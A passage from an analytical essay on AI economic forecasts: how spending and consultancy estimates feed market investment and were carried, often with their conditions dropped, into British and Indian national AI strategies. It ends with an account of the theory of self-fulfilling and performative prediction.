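The same month, CBS named him among economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade if AI continues on its current course. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 productivity estimate. If AI takes on 4.6 per cent of tasks and saves 27 per cent of the labour in them, it replaces about 1.2 per cent of all work. Tripling a 4 per cent unemployment rate would put another 8 per cent of the workforce out of a job. AI would have to do several times as much work as his formula implies, unless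 a slump caused most of those losses. The formula is sound, but its inputs describe the AI of about 2023.

### How spending forecasts feed on themselves

Forecasts of spending can influence actual spending within months. Imagine that a large cloud company tells investors that it will spend $200 billion on data centres next year. Bank analysts add this to their forecast of total AI investment. Because the money will go to chipmakers, builders and electricity companies, the analysts also raise their profit forecasts for those companies, whose shares go up. A chipmaker points to the expected demand when it asks lenders to finance a new factory. Shareholders of a rival cloud company ask why it plans to spend only $120 billion, and the rival raises its budget. Next quarter the analysts add the higher budget to their forecast.

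Goldman Sachs attributed nearly half of the 2026 growth in earnings per share in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to AI investment. It expected US corporate earnings to grow by 36 per cent in 2026 and by 11 per cent in 2027.

Accounting explains part of both the surge and the slowdown. If a chipmaker sells a cloud company $10 billion of chips that cost $4 billion to make, it reports a $6 billion profit immediately. The cloud company spreads its $10 billion cost over five years, at $2 billion a year. Before counting any income from the chips, the two companies together report $4 billion more profit in the first year and $2 billion less in each of the next four. While purchases grow quickly, profits on new chips outweigh the costs of chips bought earlier. Peter Oppenheimer, Goldman's chief global equity strategist, named these costs and rising interest payments as the main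 pressures on earnings.

Higher share prices also help to pay for the boom. In *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Goldman's estimate that gains on AI shares added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of US consumer spending over a year by making Americans feel richer. A forecast that raises AI share prices can therefore increase sales at companies unrelated to AI until those prices fall.

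Borrowing for the boom can also restrain it by raising interest rates. Long-term rates in rich countries rose by about one percentage point during 2026, and Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, partly blamed borrowing for AI. He estimated that the rise would reduce GDP by 0.6 per cent if it lasted. McKinsey estimates that investment in AI infrastructure could reach $7 trillion by 2030. If companies borrowed all of it, a one-point rise in interest rates would cost them an extra $70 billion a year.

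The banks that publish these forecasts also earn fees from the boom, as Jack Grubman's bank did from the telecoms companies he recommended. In November 2026 Goldman and the investment firm Apollo were due to lead a proposed $40.2 billion financing for SpaceX's AI expansion. But a bank's forecast for the coming year is mostly the sum of spending that companies have already announced, and they would have announced it even if Goldman had published nothing. The forecast probably matters more to a maker of transformers or cooling equipment, which needs to know whether demand will last long enough to justify a new factory.

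### Did any report move the market?

If optimistic forecasts sustain the boom, a prominent pessimistic report should weaken it. The obvious example is the report that Challapally and colleagues at MIT published in August 2025, which became famous for its figure of 95 per cent.

People quote the 95 per cent figure for two very different claims. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* says that 95 per cent of organisations see no measurable return from AI. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2026) says that 95 per cent of AI projects are failing. If every company tried 20 projects and only one succeeded at each, 95 per cent of projects would have failed, but every company would have a success, perhaps a very profitable one.

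No published study appears to have measured the report's effect on share prices. Researchers would have to compare AI shares with similar ones in the minutes after the first press coverage, because a fall over the whole week could reflect other news, including statements by AI executives. The report did not stop the spending, which Hatzius described as still rising rapidly 14 months later.

Consultants also found the 95 per cent failure figure useful. The World Economic Forum article presented research by Cognizant, which sells IT services, as a "counterbalance" to it. Cognizant estimated that AI could add $1 trillion to US GDP. A company that reads that most AI projects fail but that successful ones bring large gains has a reason to hire someone who promises to make its project succeed.

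The other candidate is a note that Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, sent on 24 October 2026. He wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". According to Lichtenberg, the note "rocked Wall Street", but his article gives no share prices from before and after it. Two days later Hatzius wrote that worries about the boom had been growing for some weeks, so Slok may have said what investors already thought. His view also went against Apollo's interest in the SpaceX financing, which makes it more likely to be sincere, though not more likely to be right.

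### Better products and rising sales

A simpler explanation for the boom is that AI became much more useful and people paid for it. The timing supports this. PwC's $15.7 trillion forecast was available to boards from 2017, but it had no visible effect on adoption for five years. In McKinsey's yearly survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of respondents whose organisations used AI stayed between 47 and 58 per cent from 2018 to 2023. Adoption rose clearly only after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. About 100 million people a month were using ChatGPT two months later, and the survey share jumped to 72 per cent in 2024 and reached 89 per cent in 2026.

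McKinsey's and Goldman's 2023 forecasts came after ChatGPT, so they cannot have started the boom either. They may have enlarged it, since the two firms used them to tell boards that the new product mattered to the whole economy.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' revenue was also rising at historically fast rates. It estimated that by early 2026 Americans would have been willing to pay $172 billion a year more for generative AI than they did, up 54 per cent from a year earlier. In the fibre boom, by contrast, traffic never grew as fast as the builders expected.

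However, some of the revenue depends on investors' expectations. Slok found that companies backed by venture capital were spending more and more on AI while mainstream companies were pulling back. If a start-up raises $10 million from investors who expect an AI boom and spends $3 million of it on AI models, it adds $3 million to the revenue that other investors cite as proof of demand. Nobody seems to know how much of the industry's revenue comes from start-ups spending investors' money in this way.

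Current sales also cannot explain how much companies are building, because they are putting up data centres for customers they don't yet have. *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), which presents research by the finance professor Jessica Wachter, describes the $1 trillion that big technology companies have committed as a bet that AI productivity will roughly triple within a few years. The companies risk bankruptcy if it does not.

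That bet rests on a forecast, but probably not a consultancy's. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. They also quote an Anthropic researcher who advises people to expect the economy to double, perhaps more than once, in the 2030s. Goldman's forecast of 7 per cent over a decade is much lower. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes AI insiders and economists who remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. The insiders work at the companies that order the data centres, so their forecasts are more likely to determine how many get built. Outside forecasts matter more to the lenders and shareholders who have to be persuaded to fund the building.

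### Payoffs and debts

The measured gains so far are modest, and economists disagree about whether they exist. The Next Web reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found US productivity had grown 1.9 per cent more since ChatGPT's launch than otherwise expected. That is already nearly three times what Acemoglu expected from AI in ten years, but AI may not have caused all of it. The figure also measures output per hour, which rises when companies give each worker more equipment, even if nobody uses the equipment any better. Slok saw no gain from AI in the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for the extra equipment and for how hard companies are using it.

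Slok also cited company accounts, in which revenue per worker, after inflation, and profit margins were rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat at the other 493 in the index. Margins could stay flat even if AI is useful to those companies. If all law firms use it to review contracts more cheaply, for example, competition may force them to cut their fees, and the clients get the benefit. The $172 billion of value to consumers does not appear in anyone's profits either. Flat revenue per worker is harder to reconcile with AI being useful, because it should rise when a company needs fewer people for the same work.

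McKinsey's survey results fall somewhere between the two views. In 2026, 44 per cent of respondents said their organisations had at least begun to scale up AI beyond pilot projects, up 6 percentage points from a year earlier. Among organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, the share was 54 per cent. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports a gap between what individual workers gain and what their companies gain. About one respondent in ten said cost had limited their organisation's use of chatbots, agents or coding tools, and Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months. Hatzius expected the investment to pay off eventually, but partly through lost jobs, which would hurt the economy in the short run.

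Investors need much more than this. McKinsey estimates that it would take about $760 billion of profit a year to justify $7 trillion of infrastructure, a return of about 11 per cent. JPMorgan calculated separately that the industry would need $650 billion of extra revenue every year, indefinitely, to earn 10 per cent on its investment at the time. These sums have to come from customers. If AI companies raise prices by 30 per cent to reach them, the value left for customers falls by $850 billion in McKinsey's model.

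Companies are borrowing some of the money. SpaceX's proposed financing, for example, would use asset-backed securities, which are debt repaid from the income of particular assets. Lending is riskier when a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. If a chipmaker invests in a start-up that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the sales look like ordinary customer demand. If the start-up then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a buyer, and lenders who relied on those sales could lose money too.

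Borrowers also have to repay their debts on time, even if the forecast they relied on comes true late. If AI adds $15.7 trillion to world GDP in 2035 instead of 2030, PwC will have been roughly right about the technology. But companies that borrowed expecting the money by 2030 may have gone bankrupt by then, like the carriers that failed before traffic filled their fibre.

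## AI forecasts in national strategies

Governments quote forecasts like these in their AI plans, most of which cost far less to carry out than the data centres. They may use a forecast to set a budget or target, to justify a decision ministers have already made, or merely as decoration. A forecast is most likely to affect the outcome when it is used to set the budget, because a different number would then have led to different spending.

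### Britain's £630 billion and £232 billion

Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016) projected the economies of 12 rich countries to 2035 twice, once on current trends and once assuming that each country had fully absorbed AI. In the second projection Britain's economy was $814 billion larger and grew by 3.9 per cent a year instead of 2.5. Frontier Economics, which advised Accenture on the model, wrote in *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence* that to benefit, a country would need to invest in AI and have "absorptive capacity", meaning sound institutions, good research, flexible organisations and healthy attitudes to data privacy.

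A year later Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the AI company BenevolentTech, reviewed Britain's AI industry for the government. Their review came out in October 2017. The first paragraph of the press release, UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), said AI could "unlock £630 billion for the UK economy". This is evidently Accenture's $814 billion, converted at about $1.29 to the pound. The release left out the date, the source and every condition, so a reader could not tell that the forecast was for 2035 or that it depended on much more than the review's 18 recommendations. Neither of the two ministers quoted in the release mentioned the number.

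Six weeks later the government used a different estimate. *Introduction to Sector Deals* (2017), a web page from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, states that AI "will add £232 billion" by 2030, "by one estimate". That figure came from the same PwC research as the $15.7 trillion estimate for the world.

PwC had been much more careful in its technical report on the method, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), which gave the worldwide gain as "up to" 14 per cent of GDP. PwC warned that the gain might never show up in growth figures, because a financial crash or a trade dispute could cancel it out. It also could not easily say how much of the gain was additional, since its baseline already included some growth from earlier AI. If adoption took ten years longer than expected, the worldwide gain in 2030 would be $11.2 trillion. Cutting the British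 figure in the same proportion gives about £165 billion. The department kept "by one estimate", but changed "up to" to "will".

The UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, an April 2018 agreement with the industry, applied PwC's forecast to the AI sector alone, citing "a potential contribution of £200 billion or 10% of UK GDP" by 2030. PwC had forecast gains across the whole economy, such as a bank catching fraud sooner or a supermarket wasting less food, whereas the AI sector consists only of the companies that make and sell AI. In a press release about the same deal, the UK government (2018) described a "£232 billion opportunity", also worth 10 per cent of GDP, though the two sums cannot both be 10 per cent of the same GDP.

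The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) later put the AI sector's contribution at £11.8 billion. To reach £200 billion by 2030, the sector would have to grow by about 60 per cent a year for six years. PwC's forecast may still turn out to be wrong, but this comparison cannot show that, because PwC did not forecast the sector's contribution.

Outsiders soon mistook the figure for the government's own. An academic critic wrote in Policy@Manchester's *Artificial intelligence and the public interest* (December 2017) that the government "expects" AI to contribute 10 per cent of GDP, and described its plans as an ambitious target. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) displayed the words "Add £232Bn to the UK economy by 2030" as a graphic, alongside a claim that AI could raise productivity by 30 per cent in some industries.

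### Did the numbers set the British budget?

The Sector Deal was worth up to £0.95 billion from government, industry and universities, of which up to £342 million came from existing budgets. It followed Hall and Pesenti's recommendations and included 200 extra doctoral places a year, fellowships to attract researchers and a new AI Council. Nothing in it suggests that anyone based the total on the £232 billion forecast.

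PwC's study is also an unlikely cause, because the UK government had named AI as a major opportunity in January 2017, five months before the study was published. Accenture's estimate was already available by then, so it could have had some influence. But in the government's *Industrial Strategy*, ministers said they had chosen AI as one of four "Grand Challenges" on the advice of leading scientists and technologists. The Sector Deal's foreword, which two ministers signed with Hall and Pesenti, contains no forecast. It warns that other countries will seize the advantage if Britain decides to "wait and see".

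PwC's forecast of £232 billion would have been a poor basis for a budget anyway. The model includes what PwC calls "passive government policy", which presumably means that governments carry on as before. If so, £232 billion is roughly what AI would bring without the Sector Deal. To decide how much to spend, a minister needs to know how much the deal would add, and neither consultancy had estimated that.

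### India's 1.3 percentage points

Accenture's Indian version of its forecast, *Artificial intelligence could add $957 billion to Indian economy* (December 2017), put the gain at 1.3 percentage points of growth a year, which would make India's income 15 per cent higher in 2035. Business Standard's *AI could help add $957 bn to Indian economy* reported that the gain depended on the "right investments", and that India lagged on key indicators of AI development. A news item on the government's business website, IndBiz (2017), credited the $957 billion to India's AI industry, the same confusion as in the British deal.

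Early in 2018 India's finance minister told NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to set up a national AI programme, and it published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* later that year. The strategy repeats Accenture's figures of 1.3 points and 2035 but omits the condition about investment. Its acknowledgements thank Accenture for a "special contribution" to the report, so Accenture helped to produce the strategy that quoted its forecast.

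NITI Aayog also wrote that "China and U.K. estimate that 26% and 10% of their GDPs" would come from AI-related activities and businesses in 2030. These are PwC's estimates, not the two governments'. PwC estimated that AI would make China's GDP 26 per cent higher than it would otherwise be, so AI's share of the total would be about 21 per cent, not 26. A few paragraphs later, NITI Aayog warned that countries that waited a few years were unlikely to catch up. PwC's estimate had passed through British policy documents before NITI Aayog used it as evidence of what a competitor expected. Gartner's blockchain forecast gained authority from the Australian Roadmap in the same way, but only within one country.

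AI forecasts did not set India's budget, because NITI Aayog deliberately left the financial implications out of its strategy. They did not set its priorities either. An analysis by McKinsey had placed agriculture in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI, and banking would have been a more obvious choice on that basis. NITI Aayog chose agriculture anyway, along with health care, education, cities and transport, because it thought private companies would not invest enough in those sectors.

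### Britain's £47 billion

The British government was more careful when it launched its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) in January 2025, giving the source, time horizon and conditions of its forecast. Its announcement, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), reprinted by the trade body ScotlandIS, attributes to the International Monetary Fund an estimate that AI could raise productivity by "as much as" 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". If fully realised, the gains would be worth "up to an average £47 billion" a year to Britain for ten years.

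The sentence is still easy to misread. Britain's GDP was about £2.9 trillion, and 1.5 per cent of that is £43 billion, so the £47 billion appears to be what AI would add each year on top of the gains from earlier years. By the tenth year the economy would be about £470 billion, or 16 per cent, larger, which is far more than PwC's 10 per cent. Few readers can have understood it that way. Nine days later *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), by the IT services company Version 1, said that AI could raise productivity by 1.5 per cent a year, "equating to £47 billion in economic value". It left out the condition that AI be fully embraced, the words "up to" and the ten-year period.

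The productivity forecast came too late to have prompted the plan. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), the minister told MPs that he had commissioned the plan from the tech entrepreneur Matt Clifford in July 2024. The government agreed to take forward all 50 of Clifford's recommendations, according to AIA (2025), a professional body for accountants. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan government response*, it promised, among other things, to keep the Archer2 supercomputer in Edinburgh running until November 2026 and to set up AI Growth Zones, where developers would get faster planning decisions on data centres. A supercomputer for scientists would have been worth keeping under almost any productivity forecast. But the Growth Zones only make sense if demand for data centres is large, so a much gloomier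 estimate might have weakened the case for them in Whitehall.

### A target that turned into a forecast

India's next report, NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), worked in the opposite direction, from a growth target back to AI's contribution. The government wants India to be a developed country, "Viksit Bharat", and thinks this requires growth of 8 per cent a year. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Add $1.4-$1.7 Trillion to GDP by 2035*, GDP would reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 at the current 5.7 per cent and $8.3 trillion at 8 per cent, a gap of $1.7 trillion. In the report, faster adoption of AI across industries closes 30 to 35 per cent of that gap, and better research and development, much of it using generative AI, closes at least another 20 to 30 per cent.

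The first share is $500–600 billion, which IBEF's *Increased adoption of AI can add US$ 500-600 billion to GDP* (2025) reported correctly. Adding the minimum for research brings the total to $0.9–1.1 trillion. A month later, the government's Press Information Bureau listed "AI could add $1.7 trillion to India's economy by 2035" among its key facts. That is the whole gap, so the bureau credited AI with all the extra growth the government wanted.

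NITI Aayog's forecast is the clearest case of a number serving as a target, because the agency started with the growth it needed and asked how much of it AI could supply. AI Spectrum India's *NITI Aayog's new AI report projects $600 billion GDP boost by 2035* reports that McKinsey provided some of the analysis and that the Cabinet has not approved the report as policy. The target did not set the main budget, because the government had already launched its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, with more than ₹10,300 crore (₹103 billion) over five years. The target could still affect later budgets, and a minister who cited the $1.7 trillion in support of one would be treating the government's growth goal as evidence that AI can meet it.

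### From government back to the consultancies

A consultancy forecasts a large gain from AI, and a government adopts the figure and starts a programme. The consultancy then cites the programme as a sign that AI is spreading, which makes its next forecast easier to believe. If this cycle continued long enough, the forecasts could gain support without anyone learning anything new about AI.

India is the best-documented example of the first three steps. *The AI Influence on the Future of India*, an advertisement feature on CNN's website, begins with Accenture's $957 billion forecast and continues: "It's no surprise then, that the government has introduced bold, multi-pronged initiatives". It cites as evidence the national AI programme and $480 million in the 2018 budget for robotics, AI and related skills. By then Accenture had contributed to the strategy, so the government's enthusiasm was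 not entirely independent of the forecast.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026, when PwC estimated that AI could add $550 billion to $600 billion to five Indian sectors by 2035. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI May Add More Than $500 Billion to India's Core Sectors*, PwC named its report *AI Edge for Viksit Bharat*, after the Indian government's goal. IANS's *AI could add $550 billion to India's economy by 2035* (2026) pointed to Maharashtra's AI platform for industrial investors and to smart meters that detect stolen electricity. In Britain, EY introduced a report on AI and productivity by noting that "policymakers worldwide recognise" the technology's potential, then cited forecasts of $13 trillion to $15.7 trillion, the larger of which is PwC's. A board might well conclude that governments had checked these figures, but the British government,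 for one, had only copied PwC's.

No documented case seems to include the last step, in which a forecaster raises an estimate because of a government programme, or a company buys AI because it read about one. The documents record only a loop of citations. That loop could still influence spending if boards find a forecast more credible once a government has repeated it, but nobody has tested that.

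### Is a rough number better than none?

Ministers have to choose between AI, batteries and hospitals before they can know what AI will be worth in 2030. If officials refuse to give an estimate, they leave the choice to whoever has the most exciting one. This is a good defence of using a forecast when the decision would be the same across the whole plausible range. If the Sector Deal raised AI's contribution in 2030 by about 0.4 per cent of the £232 billion that PwC forecast, one year's gain would cover the £0.95 billion package. If PwC's figure was ten times too high, which would put Britain near Acemoglu's estimate for the United States, the deal would have to raise the contribution by about 4 per cent. That is harder but not absurd, so ministers could reasonably have approved the deal either way.

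The defence is weaker for large commitments, such as power lines to data centres that may stand empty, and it does not excuse dropping "up to". A government that accepts outside numbers will also have many to choose from. IET's *AI could boost the British economy by £400bn by 2030, Google says* describes a forecast that Google produced with the research agency Public First. The forecast is 70 per cent higher than PwC's for the same year, and it leaves out the jobs and businesses that might be lost. In June 2026, Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group gave a higher figure of £1 trillion, though they put the condition in their title, *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right* (2026).

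Governments can also make their own estimates. The UK government's *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK* accepts only assumptions supported by economic theory and historical evidence. It therefore counts gains in productivity but not the gains PwC included from better and more personalised products. Those made up 58 per cent of PwC's worldwide gain in 2030. If the share was the same in the UK, leaving them out would cut PwC's UK estimate from £232 billion to about £97 billion.

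Even a careful total doesn't show what a policy would achieve. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an IMF paper (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It identifies bottlenecks in infrastructure, finance, regulation, skills and trade, and models companies' own decisions about whether to adopt AI. In the model, halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI would together raise the gains in output by two-thirds. The result depends on the model, and halving the constraints might be unwise for other reasons. But unlike the £630 billion figure, it is something a minister can weigh against the cost of the training and the risks of looser rules.

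## How a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own influence

The consultancies whose figures ended up in national strategies estimated what AI might add to an economy, but not how far publishing the estimate might change the result. A forecaster who wants to allow for that can start from a formula:

y = y₀ + b(f − e₀)

Here y is the outcome, and y₀ is the no-forecast outcome, which is what would have happened without the published forecast. The published forecast is f, and e₀ is what people expected before they saw it. The reaction strength, b, is how far the outcome moves when the forecast moves by one unit. The gap between f and e₀ matters because a forecast that matches what people already expect gives them no reason to change their plans.

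Suppose that robot makers in one country would sell $600 million of warehouse robots next year without any forecast, that people in the industry expect $500 million, and that b is 0.5. A forecaster who has correctly worked out the 600 and publishes it will be wrong. The figure is 100 above expectations, so sales rise by 50, to 650. Publishing 650 instead would bring sales of 675. To be right, the forecaster has to find a number that equals its own result:

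f = 600 + 0.5(f − 500), which gives f = 700

In this example, sales would be 600 without a forecast (y₀) and people expect 500 (e₀). Sales rise by half (b = ½) of the amount by which the forecast exceeds that expectation, so publishing 700 adds half of 200 and brings sales to 700. This is the self-consistent forecast, which still proves right after people have reacted to it. In general it is (y₀ − b·e₀) / (1 − b). It is accurate, but publishing it raises sales by 100. It would equal the no-forecast outcome only if people had already expected 600.

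If sales would have been 600 without a forecast, a forecaster who publishes 1,000 has overestimated the market by 400, or 67 per cent. If the reaction to the forecast then raises sales to 850, the forecast seems only 18 per cent too high, because the reaction hides 250 of the 400.

| Reaction strength (b) | Self-consistent forecast ($ million) | Sales if the forecaster publishes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
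| −1 | 550 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 567 | 350 |
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 625 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 850 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | none | 1,100 |

When b is negative, a high forecast lowers sales. For example, buyers who read that sales will boom may wait because they expect mass production to cut prices. With b at −1, a forecaster who publishes 600 sees sales of 500, corrects the forecast to 500 and sees sales of 600. The forecasts could alternate between 600 and 500 for ever, although a forecast of 550 would have been correct.

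When b is 1, every extra million in the forecast adds a million to sales, so sales always exceed the forecast by 100 and no forecast can be right. If people had initially expected 600, every forecast would come true, because only belief would determine sales.

A reaction this strong cannot continue at every level, because the number of firms with warehouses is limited. It is more plausibly weak when the forecast is low, strong in the middle and weak again when the forecast is high, so that a graph of the outcome against the forecast is S-shaped. Suppose that 10 per cent of firms will buy robots whatever anyone publishes, and another 10 per cent never will. The other 80 per cent want robots that many others also use, so that they can find spare parts and technicians. None of them buy if the forecast of adoption is 30 per cent or less. Each point above that persuades another 2 per cent of all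 firms, until the whole group buys at a forecast of 70 per cent.

This market has three self-consistent forecasts: 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The forecast of 50 is fragile, because a forecast of 55 brings adoption of 60 and a forecast of 45 brings 40. If people expected about 20 per cent beforehand, adoption without a forecast would have been 10 per cent. A forecaster could then publish either 10 or 90 and be exactly right, but only the forecast of 90 would change the outcome. Both are accurate, so the forecaster has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether the robots are worth having.

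### Can a public forecast be right?

Economists once doubted that a forecaster could allow for a forecast's own influence. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes how economists answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied price forecasts and distinguished private forecasts, which cannot change events, from public ones, which can. Herbert Simon studied election polls, which may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (an underdog effect).

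They proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome lies between fixed limits, such as 0 and 100 per cent, and depends continuously on the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 100 per cent, and the two are equal along the diagonal. A line shows the outcome that follows each forecast, from a forecast of 0 at the left edge to a forecast of 100 at the right. If the line is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal, and the forecast comes true wherever it does.

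The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. The philosopher Roger Buck took it to mean that a forecaster could keep correcting a forecast until the outcome matched. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood the theorem. In the robot market with b at −1, for example, 550 is the correct forecast, but the corrections never reach it.

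Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster would need to know a great deal, including how far people will believe the forecast. His own model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after each mistake. He divides them into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers looking for an empty road. If a good share of the group are hermits, mistakes correct themselves and the group settles on an outcome that depends on people's costs and benefits. A forecaster who understands those costs and benefits can be right without knowing how many people believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast comes true only if people fully believe it.

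Firms choosing a shared standard, as with blockchain, are trackers. Founders deciding whether to open another online steel marketplace should have been hermits, but in 2000 many of them copied one another. The model also works only if the group settles before conditions change, which rarely happens in markets for new technology.

### Objections and limits

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Aubert objected that Simon's proof had no right to use continuous variables, since votes come in whole numbers, and that mathematics alone cannot establish what is possible in society. He also thought the proof unnecessary, because experience had already shown that published election forecasts could come true. MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling* reprints part of a 1984 article in which he complained that academics knew "no better way to impress or silence a colleague" than to cite a deep theorem.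 The cosmologist Barrow repeated the point about whole numbers in a letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement. Simon returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

Aubert was right that the theorem does not strictly apply to counts. If a country has one warehouse, and its owner will buy a robot only if the forecaster predicts no purchase, no forecast can be right. With thousands of firms, the problem usually becomes negligible. If raising the forecast by one firm never changes the number of firms that buy by more than one, some forecast will be right to within one firm.

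The objection matters when many decisions change at once. Suppose a ministry subsidises robots only if forecast adoption is below 50 per cent. With the subsidy, 60 per cent of firms buy robots, and without it 40 per cent do. Any forecast below 50 per cent then leads to 60 per cent adoption, and any other forecast leads to 40 per cent, so no forecast can be right.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Using more data can cause problems because readers can infer those data from the forecast. Suppose a forecaster has seen confidential orders, and sales will be 700 if the orders are good and 500 if they are bad, unless readers change their plans. If the forecaster publishes a different figure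 in each case, readers can work out whether the orders are good and change their plans, which might bring sales to 600 either way. If the forecaster publishes 600 in both cases, readers learn nothing about the orders and keep their plans, so sales are 700 or 500. The forecaster can be right on average only by ignoring the orders.

Juan Carlos Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that forecasters need not assume continuity or know how people react if they forecast many times and add some randomness. In each round the forecaster publishes a forecast and records the error. One algorithm he uses, K29, looks for a number at which the errors of earlier, similar forecasts cancel out. If forecasts around 40 per cent have tended to be too low, for example, it chooses a higher number. After many rounds, the forecaster picks a rule at random from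 those rounds for each new case. The remaining error falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth.

In the subsidy example, this means publishing 50 per cent half the time and slightly less the other half. The average forecast and average adoption are then both 50 per cent, although each forecast misses by about 10 percentage points.

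Perdomo himself regards such forecasts as often undesirable. In his proof, an event's chance is 1 point above the published chance if that is 50 per cent or less, and 1 point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly more is right on average, and comparing the forecasts with the results will reveal almost no fault. Yet these forecasts are no more useful than a coin toss. If the forecaster had published 0, the event would have happened 1 per cent of the time, and at 100 per cent it would have happened 99 per cent of the time, so either forecast would have been almost always right.

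The method suits repeated predictions, such as a school's estimates of each pupil's chance of graduating. Counsellors often give extra help to pupils below some threshold, so the graduation rate jumps at that threshold. The method is less suited to a forecast of what AI will be worth in 2030, which has only one outcome.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) names two goals for a forecaster. A "performatively stable" forecasting rule is one that nobody would want to change after seeing the data it helped to produce, which is the machine-learning version of a self-consistent forecast. A "performatively optimal" rule has the smallest error when each rule is judged against the outcomes it would itself bring about.

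Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time if the forecaster published a neutral 50 per cent, and each 10 points added to the forecast would add 2 points to the true chance. The formula for robot sales applies here, with y₀ at 70, e₀ at 50 and b at 0.2.

| Published chance of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
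|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 74 per cent | 0.194 |
| 75 per cent (stable) | 75 per cent | 0.188 |
| 83 per cent (optimal) | 77 per cent | 0.183 |

The forecast of 75 per cent is exactly right. The forecast of 83 per cent is 6 percentage points too high but has the smallest average error, because the exaggeration makes the coin more biased, which makes its tosses easier to predict.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warned in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable forecasts can be far from optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a forecaster can predict well by "learning" how the world is or by "steering" it towards something easier to predict. They compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate. This makes default more likely, and the bank's records will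 then seem to justify the rate.

A forecaster judged only on accuracy has a reason to exaggerate any trend that readers will follow. Consultancies can exaggerate without planning to, since clients who reward accurate forecasters will reward those whose exaggerations came partly true.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated correction leads to a stable rule if the reaction is weak enough. In the robot market with b at 0.5, a forecaster who starts at 1,000 and publishes each result as the next forecast moves to 850, then 775, then 738, halving the distance to 700 each time. This method assumes that nothing else changes between forecasts, which is reasonable for loan applications but not for a market that doubles every year.

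### Forecasts with conditions

A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by estimating what would follow from each decision readers might take, without guessing which one they will choose. The Bank of England, for example, has long published inflation projections that assume interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, alongside others that assume constant rates. If projected inflation ends up below the 2 per cent target on the markets' path, readers can infer that the Bank thinks the rates markets expect are too high. Norway's central bank publishes its own expected path for interest rates.

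A technology forecaster could similarly say that robot sales will reach $600 million if makers keep to their present plans, and $850 million if they build two more factories. McKinsey did something close to this when it gave a second, lower value for AI in case AI costs 30 per cent more. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking how forecasts would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because an official who reads that an event has a 20 per cent chance does not learn whether any policy would change that chance.

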